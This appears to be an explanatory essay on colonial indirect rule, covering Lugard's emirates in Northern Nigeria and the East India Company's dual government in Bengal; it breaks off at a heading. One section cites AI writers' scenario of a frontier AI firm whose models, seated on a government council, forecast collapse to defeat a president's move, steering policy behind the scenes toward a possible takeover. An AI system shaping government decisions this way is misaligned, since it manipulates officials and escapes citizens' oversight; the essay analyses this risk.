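# Colonial indirect rule and the prospect of AI firms governing through existing states

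## What is indirect rule?

In indirect rule, a dominant power governs through rulers who keep their offices but act within limits it sets. The dominant power, which has the final say, has usually been an empire, though a trading company held that position in India for about a century, and armed groups hold it in some places today. European empires governed large parts of Africa and Asia this way in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Emirs, princes and chiefs continued to collect taxes and judge disputes, while a small number of foreign officials supervised them and controlled foreign policy and the army. The practice is far older than those empires. Rome left Herod on the throne of Judaea on similar terms.

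Under direct rule, the dominant power governs through officials whom it hires, pays and commands. Such an official has no following of his own and can lose his post at any time. Under indirect rule, it governs through a local ruler, who often has retainers, revenue and a family claim to the throne that predate the conquest. The dominant power usually posted an official alongside him, commonly called a resident, to advise him, watch him and, when it mattered, instruct him.

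Lawrence (2016), in *Colonial Approaches to Governance in the Periphery*, a conference draft on French Algeria, suggests that rule is indirect when the dominant power recognises local people as leaders, at least in name. Employing local people is not enough, since every colonial government relied on local clerks, interpreters and tax collectors, some of whom had a good deal of influence. By this test, ruling through a chief who took orders every week was indirect because he was still officially the chief, but leaving a clerk to run a colonial office during his superior's long absence was not.

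### From alliance to annexation

Relations between a strong power and a weak one range from alliance, the loosest, to annexation. In an alliance, both rulers keep their own armies and foreign policies, and either can leave. Under informal influence, the stronger power has no treaty right to govern, but it holds the weaker state's debts or keeps troops in the country, and ministers learn to consult its representative before they act. In a protectorate, the ruler signs away foreign policy and defence and usually accepts a resident from the stronger power, but he keeps his throne and much of his domestic administration. In an annexation, the stronger power ends the ruler's sovereignty and takes the territory as its own.

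Indirect rule covers the middle of this scale. It begins where informal influence becomes strong enough to decide policy, and it includes most protectorates. In 1884, soon after France had made Tunisia a protectorate, the French prime minister, Jules Ferry, argued in the Chamber of Deputies that keeping the Bey of Tunis as sovereign allowed France "to supervise from above, to govern from above" without answering for every detail of administration. Indirect rule could also continue after annexation when the annexing state found it convenient to leave local powers in place.

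*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues, 2011) considers two territorial units of very unequal power, a stronger unit A and a weaker unit B. A has some discretion over how it rules B, and an important part of that decision is how much authority to delegate. The more A delegates, the more indirect the rule. This definition applies to colonies, but also to a feudal monarchy and its principalities, an empire and its sphere of influence, or a national government and its regions. The paper's main hypothesis is that the more centralised B already is, the more indirectly A is likely to rule it, other things being equal.

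A single scale from direct to indirect rule leaves some things out, as Lawrence argues. Intermediaries in British territories could range from councils of elders with authority over a single village to monarchs with hundreds of thousands of subjects. A ruler might control the courts but not the police. He might also govern freely for years until a colonial governor deposed him.

The hardest cases for the definition are the warrant chiefs, men whom the British made chiefs by certificate in places that had no such office before. Gerring and colleagues regard this as a kind of pseudo-indirect rule, because the chiefs had little authority of their own. Mahmood Mamdani, a political theorist of colonial Africa, argues instead that colonial recognition itself gave chiefs their power, often more than any precolonial chief had held. Lawrence thinks each description fits some places, and concludes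 that the power of intermediaries should be measured case by case. That seems right. A warrant chief held a recognised office, so his district belongs under indirect rule in the formal sense, however much or little power he had in practice.

### Three types in South Asia

*Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance* (Naseemullah and Staniland, 2016) divides indirect rule into three types, based on which law applied in a territory and who held the means of force there. The examples come from British India and its successor states.

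Suzerain rule is the loosest form of indirect rule. The local state runs its internal affairs but owes allegiance to the imperial power, which controls its foreign relations. Its subjects live under local laws and customs and cannot appeal to imperial law. India's princely states were ruled this way. Mysore, in the south, fought four wars against the British and lost much of its territory, but the British kept a smaller Mysore under its own prince instead of annexing all of it because they wanted to avoid more costly fighting.

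Under hybrid rule, the state and local leaders share authority over the same area. The state writes laws for the area that differ from both local custom and its ordinary legal codes, and it raises special forces such as militias and tribal levies. The British governed the tribal areas of the North West Frontier this way. These areas lay in the mountains between the ordinary districts of British India and the Afghan border, where the inhabitants were well armed and conventional occupation would have cost too much. Officials called political agents worked there with tribal leaders and acted as diplomats, administrators and soldiers.

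Under de jure rule, the ordinary law applies and the state claims a monopoly of force, as under direct rule, but a local strongman does the daily enforcing. Naseemullah and Staniland put the landlord areas of Bengal and much of northern India in this category. There the government taxed landlords, who taxed the cultivators, whereas in much of the south and west it taxed each cultivator directly. In 1910–11, Madras, in the south, and the United Provinces, in the north, raised similar sums from similar areas of farmland, 64.9 million and 67 million rupees. To recover what people owed, the state took 1.8 million coercive actions in Madras but only 216,000 in the United Provinces. These figures include only the state's actions, and in the north much of the pressure on tenants came from landlords, so the lower figure does not mean that northern tenants were under less pressure.

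The de jure type fits the idea of indirect rule least well. A landlord had no throne or recognised government office, so he would fail Lawrence's test. Naseemullah and Staniland accept that this type is less clearly distinct from direct rule, since the same law applies under both. To tell the two apart in practice, they look for private armies or police, private jails and actual control over tax collection.

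A territory's legal status does not determine which type of rule it is under. After the British annexed Punjab in 1849, a single provincial administration applied direct and de jure rule in the farming districts and hybrid rule in the tribal areas, and did so until 1901.

### The main cases

Historians return most often to seven cases:

- In Northern Nigeria, Frederick Lugard, the first British High Commissioner, governed through the emirs of the Sokoto Caliphate after British forces conquered it in 1903.
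- In Buganda, a kingdom on the northern shore of Lake Victoria, the British recognised the king and his chiefs in an agreement of 1900 and left local administration to them.
- In India, several hundred princes governed roughly two-fifths of the subcontinent under British supervision until 1947.
- In the Malay states, from 1874 onwards, sultans accepted British residents whose advice they had to follow on everything except Malay religion and custom.
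- In Egypt, Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, directed the government's policy from 1883 to 1907 with the rank of consul-general and a British garrison in the country.
- In Morocco, the French kept the sultan on his throne under a protectorate treaty of 1912 and governed through a resident-general.
- In the Dutch East Indies, the Dutch administered Java through regents from the Javanese nobility, who worked beside Dutch officials.

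Formal rank was a poor guide to who made the decisions. A British resident in the Malay states could cite a treaty when he gave advice. Cromer had no comparable right to command Egyptian ministers, and Egypt was still legally an Ottoman province, but ministers who resisted him did not stay in office long.

### Doctrine and practice

Older accounts contrast British indirect rule with French direct rule. British writers spoke of preserving native institutions, while the French spoke of assimilation, or remaking colonies on the model of France. By the twentieth century, however, many of the French had come to prefer "association" with local authorities.

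British and French rule did differ, but mostly in degree. Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, counted how many precolonial African states lost their line of succession under each empire. Seven in ten did under French rule, about twice the British share. The empires differed in kind in one respect. In eight British colonies, officials put in less administrative effort and handed over more power where they found centralised institutions, as Gerring and colleagues would predict, but Müller-Crepon found no such pattern in the French colonies.

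In Algeria, its most important colony, France ruled partly through Arab chiefs, although scholars usually treat the colony as a model of direct rule. In the 1840s, the French officer in charge of Arab affairs studied how Abd el-Kader, the leader of Algerian resistance, had run his own administration, and persuaded the governor to rule through chiefs in much the same way. The same army used extreme violence against tribes that resisted. A single label for the whole colony over the whole period would be wrong for a large part of its people, because the form of administration changed over time and differed between areas. According to census figures in Lawrence, about 1.4 million people still lived under military administration in 1875, and just over 1 million under civilian officials. By 1902, fewer than 600,000 lived under the military and more than 4.1 million under civilians.

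Colonial officers often practised indirect rule before anyone set out a doctrine for it. Lugard published his well-known account of the system, *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, in 1922, about two decades after he had begun governing Northern Nigeria with little money and few staff. Residents had worked at the courts of Indian rulers long before that. Many historians now think that colonial officers improvised most of their policy and found the principles later. Lawrence accepts much of this but doubts that colonial rule was quite so haphazard, because officers in different places faced similar pressures, above all the fear of revolt.

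Even when officials followed a plan, it could fail in practice. The French in Tunisia set up separate courts for Tunisians and for French citizens. Litigants then claimed whichever identity would get them into the court they preferred. French officials had to sort out these claims, which involved them in courts that Tunisians were supposed to run themselves.

### The agency problem and legitimacy

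The agency problem helps explain why indirect rule succeeded or failed. It is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when his interests differ from yours and you cannot see everything he does. Suppose that a resident wants the full tax from a district and the emir wants to keep part of it for his household. The emir knows what each village paid, but the resident has to rely mostly on what the emir tells him. The resident can have the emir dismissed, but a successor will face the same temptation and may command less obedience.

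*The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a dominant power's choice between competent agents and tight control. Competent agents are hard to control because the dominant power needs what they contribute, which gives them leverage. Tight control prevents agents from developing or using their abilities, and then policy fails for lack of competence. In colonial terms, an emir with a strong following could deliver taxes and labour but could also withhold them. A warrant chief without a following was easier to command but less useful.

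Legitimacy is the belief of the governed that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. It saves the ruler money, because people who think a tax is rightly due will pay it without being threatened by soldiers. Colonial officials hoped to borrow this belief from the rulers they kept in place, and they expected people to be slower to rebel against their own leaders than against foreigners. Evidence for this is hard to find. In *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Letsa and Wilfahrt (2020) compared people on either side of an old colonial border in Africa and found that those on the anglophone side regard their local institutions as more legitimate. But their evidence on the power of chiefs was mixed, so the result does not show that chiefs were the cause.

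Both ideas appear in *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo. The more power a village chief had over the villagers compared with the armed group, the more the group ruled through him. The chief's support helped make the group legitimate, and over time the group used that legitimacy to collect more of the taxes itself and take over his role as judge.

### Why the comparison with AI firms arises

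Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to draw on this history because a frontier AI firm, one that develops the most capable AI systems, might leave elections, ministers and courts in place while deciding policy behind the scenes. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, uses the phrase "AI Raj" and likens the firms to the East India Company, which came to tax and judge millions of Indians. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar argument about countries that cannot inspect, replace or refuse the AI systems they depend on. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* imagines an AI firm that holds three of nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's analysis. When the president tries to block the firm's merger, the council's models forecast economic collapse, and the proposal dies. Years later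 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to. On the scale from alliance to annexation, this would be informal influence, close to Cromer's position in Egypt. But Cromer had a garrison, and the historian William Dalrymple noted in a 2026 essay on the Company, reported by Common Dreams, that technology firms have no army.

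## How did Lugard's system work in Northern Nigeria?

Northern Nigeria is the best-known example of indirect rule because the British copied its methods across much of tropical Africa. Frederick Lugard devised most of them there between 1900 and 1906. He returned in 1912 to unite the north with Southern Nigeria, and retired in 1918. Lugard was an army officer who had served in India and Burma before he went to Africa. In an 1893 book about his time in East Africa, he wrote that a British resident in Uganda should "rule through and by the chiefs".

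*Native Administration in Nigeria* (1937), by the British academic Margery Perham, gives the most detailed account of how the system worked day to day. Perham spent nine months in the country and sat in on courts and council meetings. She got most of her information from colonial officials and admitted that she might have seen the subject too much from their side.

### Conquest and reappointment

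Most people in the far north were Hausa farmers, craftsmen and traders. In the early nineteenth century, Muslim reformers from another people, the Fulani, overthrew the Hausa kings and founded the Sokoto Caliphate, an empire of about twenty emirates. Each emir paid tribute to the Sultan of Sokoto, who confirmed him in office.

A private company made the first British attempt to govern these states through their rulers. In 1897, the Royal Niger Company, a chartered trading firm, drove out the emir of Bida and recognised a successor who agreed to follow its directions. An officer on the expedition wrote that the firm was following the example of the East India Company. The Royal Niger Company had too few men to enforce the arrangement, and the old emir returned. The British government took over the company's political powers in 1900 and sent Lugard.

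Lugard occupied the emirates over the next three years. Some rulers resisted, and his troops drove them out. In Bauchi in 1902, the notables chose a new emir on British terms without a fight. In Bornu, a separate kingdom in the north-east that an invader had recently devastated, the British restored the old ruling family.

Kano and Sokoto held out longest. The sultan wrote to Lugard that there could be no dealings between them except as "between Mussulmans and Unbelievers", and spoke of war. Early in 1903, about 800 African soldiers and 36 Europeans marched on Kano and stormed a gate in its 11-mile wall. The defenders suffered heavy losses, but most townspeople only watched, and the market was busy three days later. The troops then took Sokoto after a short fight.

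Perham thought Britain could not have annexed the north without some fighting. M. Hiskett was more critical of Lugard. In his introduction to the 1968 edition of *Native Races and Their Rulers* (1918) by Temple, one of Lugard's senior officers, Hiskett wrote that Lugard did not understand what Islamic law required of a sultan when non-Muslims made political demands on him, and took the resulting delays as insults.

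Lugard kept the emirs partly because he lacked staff and money, but he had already favoured ruling through chiefs in his 1893 book. At Kano, he made the defeated emir's brother the new emir and read out the terms to him and six leading chiefs. At Sokoto, the leaders told Lugard that the British should give the new sultan a gown and turban, since earlier sultans had given these to each new emir. Lugard used the same idea in his legal argument to London, which was that the Fulani held the country by conquest, so Britain could take over their supremacy by the same right.

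The Fulani rulers also had reason to want British support. Shortly before Sokoto fell, Marafa, a relative of the sultan, begged him not to talk of fleeing, because their subjects "would almost certainly throw off their allegiance". Marafa became sultan soon afterwards.

### The terms of appointment

Each emir received a letter setting out the conditions of his office, a practice Lugard took from British India. The terms at Kano left the courts, Islamic law and the usual rules of succession in place. They banned cruel punishments, slave raiding and slave trading, but tolerated domestic slavery for the time being. The government had to confirm all death sentences and could veto a successor or depose an emir.

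Lugard (1922), in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, described taxing a people, controlling their firearms and deposing their worst rulers as "acts of sovereignty". He listed six powers that the colonial government should keep, and did not regard them as temporary:

- Emirs could not raise troops or give anyone permission to carry arms, and their police went unarmed.
- Only the government could impose a tax, although the emir's officials assessed and collected it.
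- The government made the laws. An emir could enforce local custom unless it conflicted with an ordinance or with British ideas of humanity, and he could make local rules if the governor approved them.
- The governor could take land for public or commercial use. Emirs went on allotting farmland, but in law they did so as his delegates.
- The government dealt directly with outsiders, both European and African. Most of them lived in townships outside the emir's jurisdiction.
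- The governor confirmed or rejected each new chief, and could depose any chief for misrule "or other adequate cause".

Foreign relations are not listed separately. European governments had already settled Nigeria's borders among themselves, and an emir without an army or authority over foreigners had little means of conducting a foreign policy.

Within these limits, the emir ran courts, a prison and a police force, allotted land and kept a share of the tax. He also appointed and dismissed the chiefs under him, although the *Northern Nigeria* volume of the Colonial Reports calls the government the suzerain, or overlord, "whose sanction is required for all appointments". The emir could not pass a law, set a tax or name his heir without permission, so Lugard's description of his authority over his own people as "absolute" hardly fits.

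At least one emir later resented the limits, although Lugard had written that, as far as he knew, the emirs never had. A township of European, Syrian and southern Nigerian traders grew up outside the walls of Kano and attracted some of the emir's own subjects. In a letter that Perham quotes, the emir asked how men could live at the gates of the city "and yet not be subject to the rules of the city".

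### Residents, District Officers and native authorities

A Resident took charge of each province, which might contain several emirates. District Officers under him supervised smaller areas called divisions. Lugard chose the title "Resident" instead of "Commissioner" because he wanted the post to be more diplomatic than administrative. He told his staff that how much a Resident had to administer would depend on the influence and ability of the local chiefs.

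The emir had a hierarchy of his own, which the law recognised as the native authority. In the 1930s, the emir of Kano governed about two million people through a council of four ministers, thirty district heads and some 1,200 village heads. One minister advised on law, and the others looked after the city, the districts and the treasury. The emir and his council met daily in the palace and once a week with the Resident. At the meeting Perham attended, the emir sat on a chair and his ministers on the floor. They discussed the price of groundnuts, the grain harvest and a minister's pilgrimage to Mecca. The emir asked the government to close its schools during Ramadan, when the boys were fasting. The Resident agreed to raise the matter but said the request was unlikely to succeed.

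British instructions were supposed to go down through the emir. He turned the Resident's advice into his own orders and sent them to the district heads, who passed them to the villages. When a District Officer toured, the emir's messenger went with him and spoke for him. In his *Political Memoranda*, the standing instructions to officers, Lugard told them not to interview a subordinate chief unless the chief's superior was present. Officers did not always follow such rules. *Indirect Rule*, the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue of part of Lugard's papers, lists a 1928 circular reminding them to send advice and instructions through the emirs' representatives.

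The British preserved the hierarchy but also changed it considerably. Before the conquest, the emirs had granted scattered estates to supporters who lived at court and left agents to collect the tribute. The tribute passed through at least three people before it reached the emir. British Residents gathered these estates into compact districts and made the holders live there as working officials, which the emir of Kano particularly disliked. In 1916, officials merged Kano's 4,000 village units into 450. The new units were too large, and many headmen who had lost their posts kept enough influence to disrupt them, so the British gradually increased the number again.

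In the native courts, an Islamic judge called an alkali heard most cases without lawyers. By 1906, the government had recognised 109 courts and sorted them into four grades. Nine of the courts could pass a death sentence. A Resident could enter any court, order a rehearing, change a sentence or move a case to his own court. In practice he interfered little, partly because the British had promised not to meddle with religion, which included Islamic law. An alkali at Bichi, a small town near Kano, told Perham that in sixteen and a half years he could remember only one query from Kano about his work. She thought the British probably supervised the courts less closely than any other part of the government.

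### One year's tax in Kano

At first, the emirs treated tax revenue as their own. From 1904 they had to hand a quarter of it to the colonial government, but they could spend the rest as they liked. The native treasury, which put the emirate's revenue under a budget, began as a local experiment. Perham recounts its origin from a second-hand story and warns that it may not be reliable. During a revolt near Sokoto, a Resident in another emirate needed a fort built quickly, and one district head supplied thousands of men. Soon afterwards the British deposed the emir for incompetence and replaced him with the district head, who came from outside the usual ruling families and depended heavily on British support. The new emir and his Resident agreed that he would keep about £3,000 of the £14,000 revenue as income and that the rest would pay for fixed salaries and public works. By 1911, native treasuries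 were operating in the other emirates.

By the early 1930s, Kano's tax year began with an estimate of what people earned. A British officer visited a district from time to time, counted its people and studied their soil, crops, crafts and distance from market. He then set the district's total tax at a small percentage of their estimated income. In one small, outlying district with 37 villages, the most recent year's tax brought in £7,291 from farming and £636 from industry, or £7,927 in all.

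The district head, usually with a British officer, toured the villages and announced how much tax each one owed. He gave the elders of each hamlet a paper showing the amount, initialled by the officer. The elders met and, over three to five days, divided the sum among their taxpayers according to what each could afford. The village head reviewed the result and had a scribe write it down, and the district head checked it and issued printed forms. Taxpayers then brought their money to the village head and received individual receipts. The emir's minister for the districts kept the totals in Kano, and towards the end of the season he drove around to hurry the payments along.

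In emirates with fully organised treasuries, the colonial government's share rose from the original quarter to a half, fell to 30 per cent in 1928 and rose again to 40 per cent in 1933–34. At the 30 per cent rate, about £2,380 of the small district's £7,927 would have gone to the colonial government and about £5,550 to Kano's native treasury.

The emir and other chiefs were paid from the treasury's share. In 1935, the emir of Kano received a salary of £6,000 and £2,500 for his establishment, equal to about 4 per cent of the treasury's recent annual income. District heads earned between £180 and £1,000. Village heads once kept a tenth of the tax they collected, but from 1929 the treasury set aside £25,000 a year for their salaries. The rest paid for judges, police, prisons, roads, schools and a hospital.

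Temple preferred this system to a flat tax on every man, because it gave the village council serious work and held the community together. Perham points out that it also gave powerful villagers a chance to overcharge weaker ones. She thought people had some protection, since it was hard to keep secrets in a village and a family could move to another headman. People could also complain, and the district head at Bichi told her that he had received about fifty complaints that year and that most were justified. The estimates were often rough. Some officers chose a reasonable average tax per person and worked backwards from it to the community's supposed income.

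Lugard valued how the tax looked to the people who paid it. The governor fixed the rate, but the emir's own officials assessed and collected the tax, so it appeared to be the emir's. The native treasury paid the chiefs, so people would not regard them as government employees.

### How the British kept watch

For Lugard, good administration depended on decentralisation, continuity and cooperation. Decentralisation meant leaving decisions to the official or chief closest to the matter. A governor was supposed to trust his Residents, and an emir to delegate to his district heads. Continuity meant keeping the same policy, and as far as possible the same people, for a long time. To maintain it, Lugard continued to govern Nigeria while on leave, from a room in the Colonial Office in London. Cooperation applied to everyone in the administration, but above all to British staff and local rulers.

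Officers relied on tours and written records to check what local rulers told them. In the tax season, three or four of them toured Kano for about a fortnight, making surprise visits and hearing complaints. Courts kept case registers, and district heads sent monthly reports on rainfall, crops, prisoners and cattle deaths. Clerks in Kano could work out the average tax per man in each village, so an unusual figure would stand out before any officer went there. Every year the emir and the Resident drew up a budget, which the Lieutenant-Governor, the head of the northern administration, had to approve.

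Officers did not stay long enough in one place to supervise the emirs well. Moving them around could in theory have kept a Resident from growing too close to an emir, and Lugard worried that some Residents would find it hard to resist an emir's spending plans, but in Kano the frequent changes weakened supervision. After the First World War, the emirate had eight changes of officer in charge in twenty months, under an emir who was infirm and indecisive. By Perham's account, two or three thousand slaves and hangers-on gathered around him, and favourites took over the work of the official ministers. Embezzlement spread. In some cases the emir's court passed sentence first and began to collect evidence only when someone appealed.

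### When advice became an order

Lugard wrote that a Resident's advice on general policy "must be followed", although the emir would issue the resulting instructions as his own. Officers usually preferred persuasion. One District Officer told Perham that he had persuaded Kano's chief alkali to cut the prison sentence for adultery from two years to one. The emir, after similar persuasion, had just issued a rule that courts must treat people of all religions alike, but the alkali said he did not see how that could be.

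Chiefs sometimes used the difference between advice and an order to protect themselves. When Perham asked to visit the chief alkali's court, the alkali and the emir's legal minister objected to having a woman there. They offered to admit her if the Resident ordered it and took responsibility, but he declined, and she did not get in.

The British had the most leverage when a throne fell vacant. Officials had disagreed about how to deal with the disorder in Kano, and some wanted a period of more direct rule. When a new emir succeeded in 1926, the British presented him with a programme of reforms. He had to bar slaves from office, remove most of the palace hangers-on, give his ministers defined duties and meet the Resident at least once a week. He objected to the palace removals but accepted the conditions.

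The government's final sanction was to depose an emir, and in 1931 it deposed even the Sultan of Sokoto, Muhammadu Tambari, who had held the title since 1924. Perham says of his rule only that he had "long been unsatisfactory as a chief". By her account, he caused a scandal by turning to magic, fled into French territory, and was deposed after he came back. At a conference that year, the other emirs condemned his irreligion and his flight, and the government banished him to a non-Muslim area on their advice. Perham took their speeches as a sign of loyalty to the Crown, but they are weak evidence of what the emirs privately thought, since the government could depose any of them too.

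Historians disagree about how freely local people chose the emirs. Perham insisted that appointment by traditional methods was "no fiction", though she conceded that the government had at times tried discreetly to influence the choice. Tibenderana (1987), in *The Role of the British Administration in the Appointment of the Emirs*, disputes this for Sokoto Province. He argues that the men who became emirs there between 1903 and 1930 had traditional claims, but that the British chose them over the heads of the kingmakers, the notables who by custom made the choice. If this is right, the sultan whom the government deposed in 1931 was one it had selected. Tibenderana suggests that officials were preoccupied with the security of British rule and suspected that the kingmakers might pick opponents of it.

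### How much did the emirs decide?

In *The Irony of Indirect Rule in Sokoto Emirate*, Tibenderana describes the sultan and the other northern emirs under colonial rule as "powerless". *Constructing Colonial Power* (2011), a study of Kano, argues nearly the opposite, that African elites played the central role in shaping indirect rule. The British needed the emirs but also wanted to reform their governments, and this contradiction gave the emirs and their allies room to manoeuvre.

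Perham's evidence supports both views, depending on the subject. The emirs had little control over major spending. When she asked officers which parts of the native treasury budgets showed the rulers' influence, they could seldom name any. Kano's treasury paid most of the £309,000 cost of a water and electricity system, and she would say only that the emir and his council had probably understood and agreed to it to some degree. But Kano's treasury clerks knew the accounts better than the British officers who came with her. On religion, courts and the education of girls, the emirs and their ministers argued openly for their own views and slowed changes they disliked.

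The emirs also benefited from what the British did not know. Officers hesitated to depose a ruler because they doubted they would find a better one. While he remained in office, they supported him in public and kept their complaints in confidential files. People with a grievance had to get past the emir's own servants to reach a British officer. One minor emir, on a salary of £800, spent about £6,000 on marrying into the sultan's family and ordered his village heads to contribute. His police had instructions to keep informers away from the District Officer, and one man who did reach the Resident went to prison for a year on a frivolous charge. In another small state, the British learned of the ruler's misconduct only when large numbers of his subjects moved away. Even after deposing him, officers struggled to collect evidence because people were afraid he would come back.

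## How did a private company rule through Indian governments?

The English East India Company was a London trading firm chartered in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it made its money mainly by shipping cloth and other goods to Europe. According to Parker's doctoral thesis (1977), its directors came from trade and finance and resisted every move by their employees in India to acquire territory. Between 1757 and 1765, those employees nevertheless made the Company the dominant power in Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal Empire. At first the Company governed Bengal through the nawab, who was nominally the emperor's governor but by then ruled almost independently.

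### Making and unmaking nawabs

In 1756, the nawab Siraj-ud-daula captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, helped retake it and then joined a plot of bankers and courtiers to put Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, on the throne. The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting, and Clive's much smaller force won. As nawab, Mir Jafar compensated the Company for its losses and gave large gifts to its officers, including about £234,000 to Clive.

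*The Making of British India* (Muir, 1915) collects many of the period's letters and treaties. Muir greatly admired British rule in India, but titled his chapter on these years "power without responsibility". Mir Jafar could not pay what he had promised, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who handed over three districts in return. Mir Kasim then paid off the Company's debt and his army's arrears, cut the cost of the court and brought the great landholders under control. Henry Vansittart, the Company's governor, advised him to save money and train a good army, and within two years Mir Kasim felt strong enough to defy the British. Clive later thought it had been a mistake to encourage him.

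Mir Qasim, the nawab of Bengal, lost his throne after a quarrel with the Company over private trade. The Company paid its junior employees as little as £15 a year and let them trade within Asia on their own account. The emperor had exempted the Company's own trade from customs duties, and its employees used the exemption for private dealings in salt, betel and tobacco inside Bengal. Their Indian agents, called gomastas, did the same and often ignored the nawab's officials. In 1762, Warren Hastings, a Company official who later governed Bengal, travelled upriver and saw an English flag on nearly every boat he passed. People had fled most of the small towns on his route before he arrived because they feared the Company's soldiers.

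Mir Kasim responded in March 1763 by abolishing the duties for everyone. Indian merchants could now compete on equal terms, and the English had lost nothing the exemption entitled them to. Most of the Company's council in Calcutta still insisted that he tax Indian merchants again, and only Vansittart and Hastings sided with him. One member argued that a nawab could not remove a duty without the emperor's permission, although the Company had replaced nawabs without waiting for such permission.

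War began when the head of the Company's post at Patna attacked the city. Mir Kasim lost battle after battle, had many of his prisoners murdered and fled to Awadh, the large state to the west. The Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne and defeated the ruler of Awadh at Buxar in 1764. Mir Jafar died early the next year, and a boy, Najm-ud-daula, succeeded him.

### The grant of 1765

Clive returned to Bengal in 1765 with orders to restore discipline among the Company's employees. He could probably have claimed the province outright but thought conquest would unite India against the Company. He also did not want another capable nawab. He proposed to convince the nawab that only Company troops could protect him from foreign enemies and his own officers. The officers, in turn, were to expect the Company to protect them from the nawab. Muir remarks that Clive's plan contained no sense of duty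 to the people of Bengal.

The Company's legal authority came from the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, who had no capital city and little money. On 12 August 1765 he made the Company diwan, or chief revenue officer, of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Banglapedia's *Diwani* explains that the Mughals had divided authority in each province between a diwan, who controlled the revenue, and a governor, who controlled the army, police and criminal justice. The emperor appointed both so that each would check the other. Bengal's nawabs had long since reduced the diwan to a subordinate, and Clive persuaded the emperor that appointing the Company would restore the old system and the tribute that went with it.

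The Company promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year, or about £260,000. In a separate agreement it fixed the nawab's allowance at nearly 5.4 million rupees, about £530,000. A third of this was for his household and the rest for soldiers, guards and other costs of government, which were "on no account ever to exceed" the agreed sum. The Company kept the remaining revenue from the provinces. People in London expected the provinces to yield about £3 million a year, which would have left the Company some £2.2 million to pay for the army and buy goods for export. On the same estimate, the government share of the nawab's allowance was about 12 per cent of the revenue, and he had to use it to keep order among perhaps 30 million people.

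Clive chose Indian officials rather than Englishmen to collect the taxes. He made Muhammad Reza Khan, an experienced official, deputy diwan in Bengal and gave Shitab Rai the same post in Bihar. Because the nawab was a minor, the Company also nominated his deputy, and it again chose Reza Khan. Reza Khan therefore collected the revenue for the Company and ran the police and criminal courts for the nawab. The Mughals had separated the two offices so that neither holder could control the province, but Clive gave both to a man who needed the Company's support to keep either. History Home's *British India* notes that the nawab had no army and could get the money to raise one only from the Company.

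### How the money came apart from the duty

Historians call this arrangement the dual government. It was a form of indirect rule, but the Company took the surplus from Bengal's taxes, whereas in Kano at least half the tax stayed in the emirate. The Company spent much of this money in Bengal on cloth and other goods to sell in Europe. In theory, the nawab's officials dealt with complaints about disorder, but they could not discipline the Company's employees, who caused much of it.

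Those officials could give weavers little protection. William Bolts, a former Company employee, wrote in 1772 that gomastas made weavers sign contracts, forced advances on them and had those who refused flogged. The gomastas then set prices 15 to 40 per cent below the open-market price. If a weaver tried to sell to the Dutch or French, the gomasta might post guards over him and cut the unfinished piece from the loom. Bolts had fallen out with the Company and had reason to exaggerate, but Muir judges his account substantially true. In 1765 the Company's own directors had condemned the way their employees conducted private trade.

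Pressure for revenue made matters worse in the countryside. In May 1769, Richard Becher, a senior Company official, reported that the people were worse off than before 1765. Earlier nawabs had agreed on moderate sums with the zamindars, the landholders who collected tax from the peasants. Most zamindars expected to keep their districts, so they had an interest in the next harvest, and moneylenders would advance them cash in a bad season. When zamindars could not or would not pay the larger sums that the Company wanted, Reza Khan's administration sent in contractors. The highest bidder usually got the district, with no assurance of keeping it beyond the year, and nobody checked what he took from the peasants.

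This is the agency problem in a severe form. A contractor who may be gone next year gains nothing by leaving a peasant enough seed or cattle to plant again, and the Company judged him mainly by whether he paid on time. Becher contrasted these districts with Burdwan, where revenue contractors held leases of at least three years and English officials supervised them. He thought Burdwan was flourishing, but he also wanted the Company to manage the revenue openly, so his account was partly advocacy.

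In the same year the Company appointed English "supravisors" to the districts. They were told to study the land, expose illegal charges and protect the peasants. Later they were told to interfere as little as possible in tax collection, although they could block a decision until their superior ruled on it. They reported to the Company's representative at the nawab's court in Murshidabad, not to the council in Calcutta. They could also keep trading privately in the districts they inspected.

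Order in Bengal depended on the willingness of one governor, Clive, to restrain his own colleagues. Muir calls the system a complete failure from the outset, but according to Banglapedia, Reza Khan managed well enough while Clive was there to support him and lost influence over the Company's men after Clive left in 1767.

### The famine

The rice crop was poor in 1768, and in 1769 the rains failed. In November the Calcutta council warned London of a likely famine and said it had ordered six months' grain for the army. By May 1770 it was reporting that more than a third of the people of Purnea, a district in the north, had died. Reza Khan began a letter that month with an assurance that he was still working hard at the revenue collections, then described dried-up ponds, fires and thousands of deaths.

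Famine Tales' *Chhiattor-er Monnontor [The Bengal Famine of 1769-70]*, a University of Exeter project, gives a traditional figure of ten million dead. The Environment & Society Portal puts this at a third of the population and attributes the famine to drought, bad harvests and British policy. The scale of the disaster is not in doubt, but the exact total is uncertain because nobody counted the dead and Bengal had no census for another century.

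Drought caused the crop failure, and migration and smallpox added to the deaths. The dual government contributed by continuing to take money out of the countryside when people most needed it to buy food. Officials raised the land tax by 10 per cent, and the Company collected more in 1770–71, the famine year, than in the year of dearth before it. The nawab's government had the traditional duty to protect his subjects, but its fixed allowance could not pay for relief on that scale. The Company could have cut the tax or bought grain, but it had never accepted responsibility for feeding people.

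Private trade did further damage. Becher and Reza Khan accused Englishmen's agents of cornering the grain and forcing peasants to sell even their seed. The directors in London were astonished that the council had named no one and held no inquiry, and they suspected that the profiteers were senior enough to prevent one. The directors' anger was probably genuine, but they had also pressed Bengal for more revenue year after year, and it suited them to blame employees.

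A government with full responsibility might have cut taxes sooner, but it would not necessarily have prevented mass deaths. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, long after the British had taken over the administration. The records of 1770 support the narrower conclusion that those who controlled the revenue lost very little, at first, when the people who paid it starved.

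### Why the Company took over in 1772

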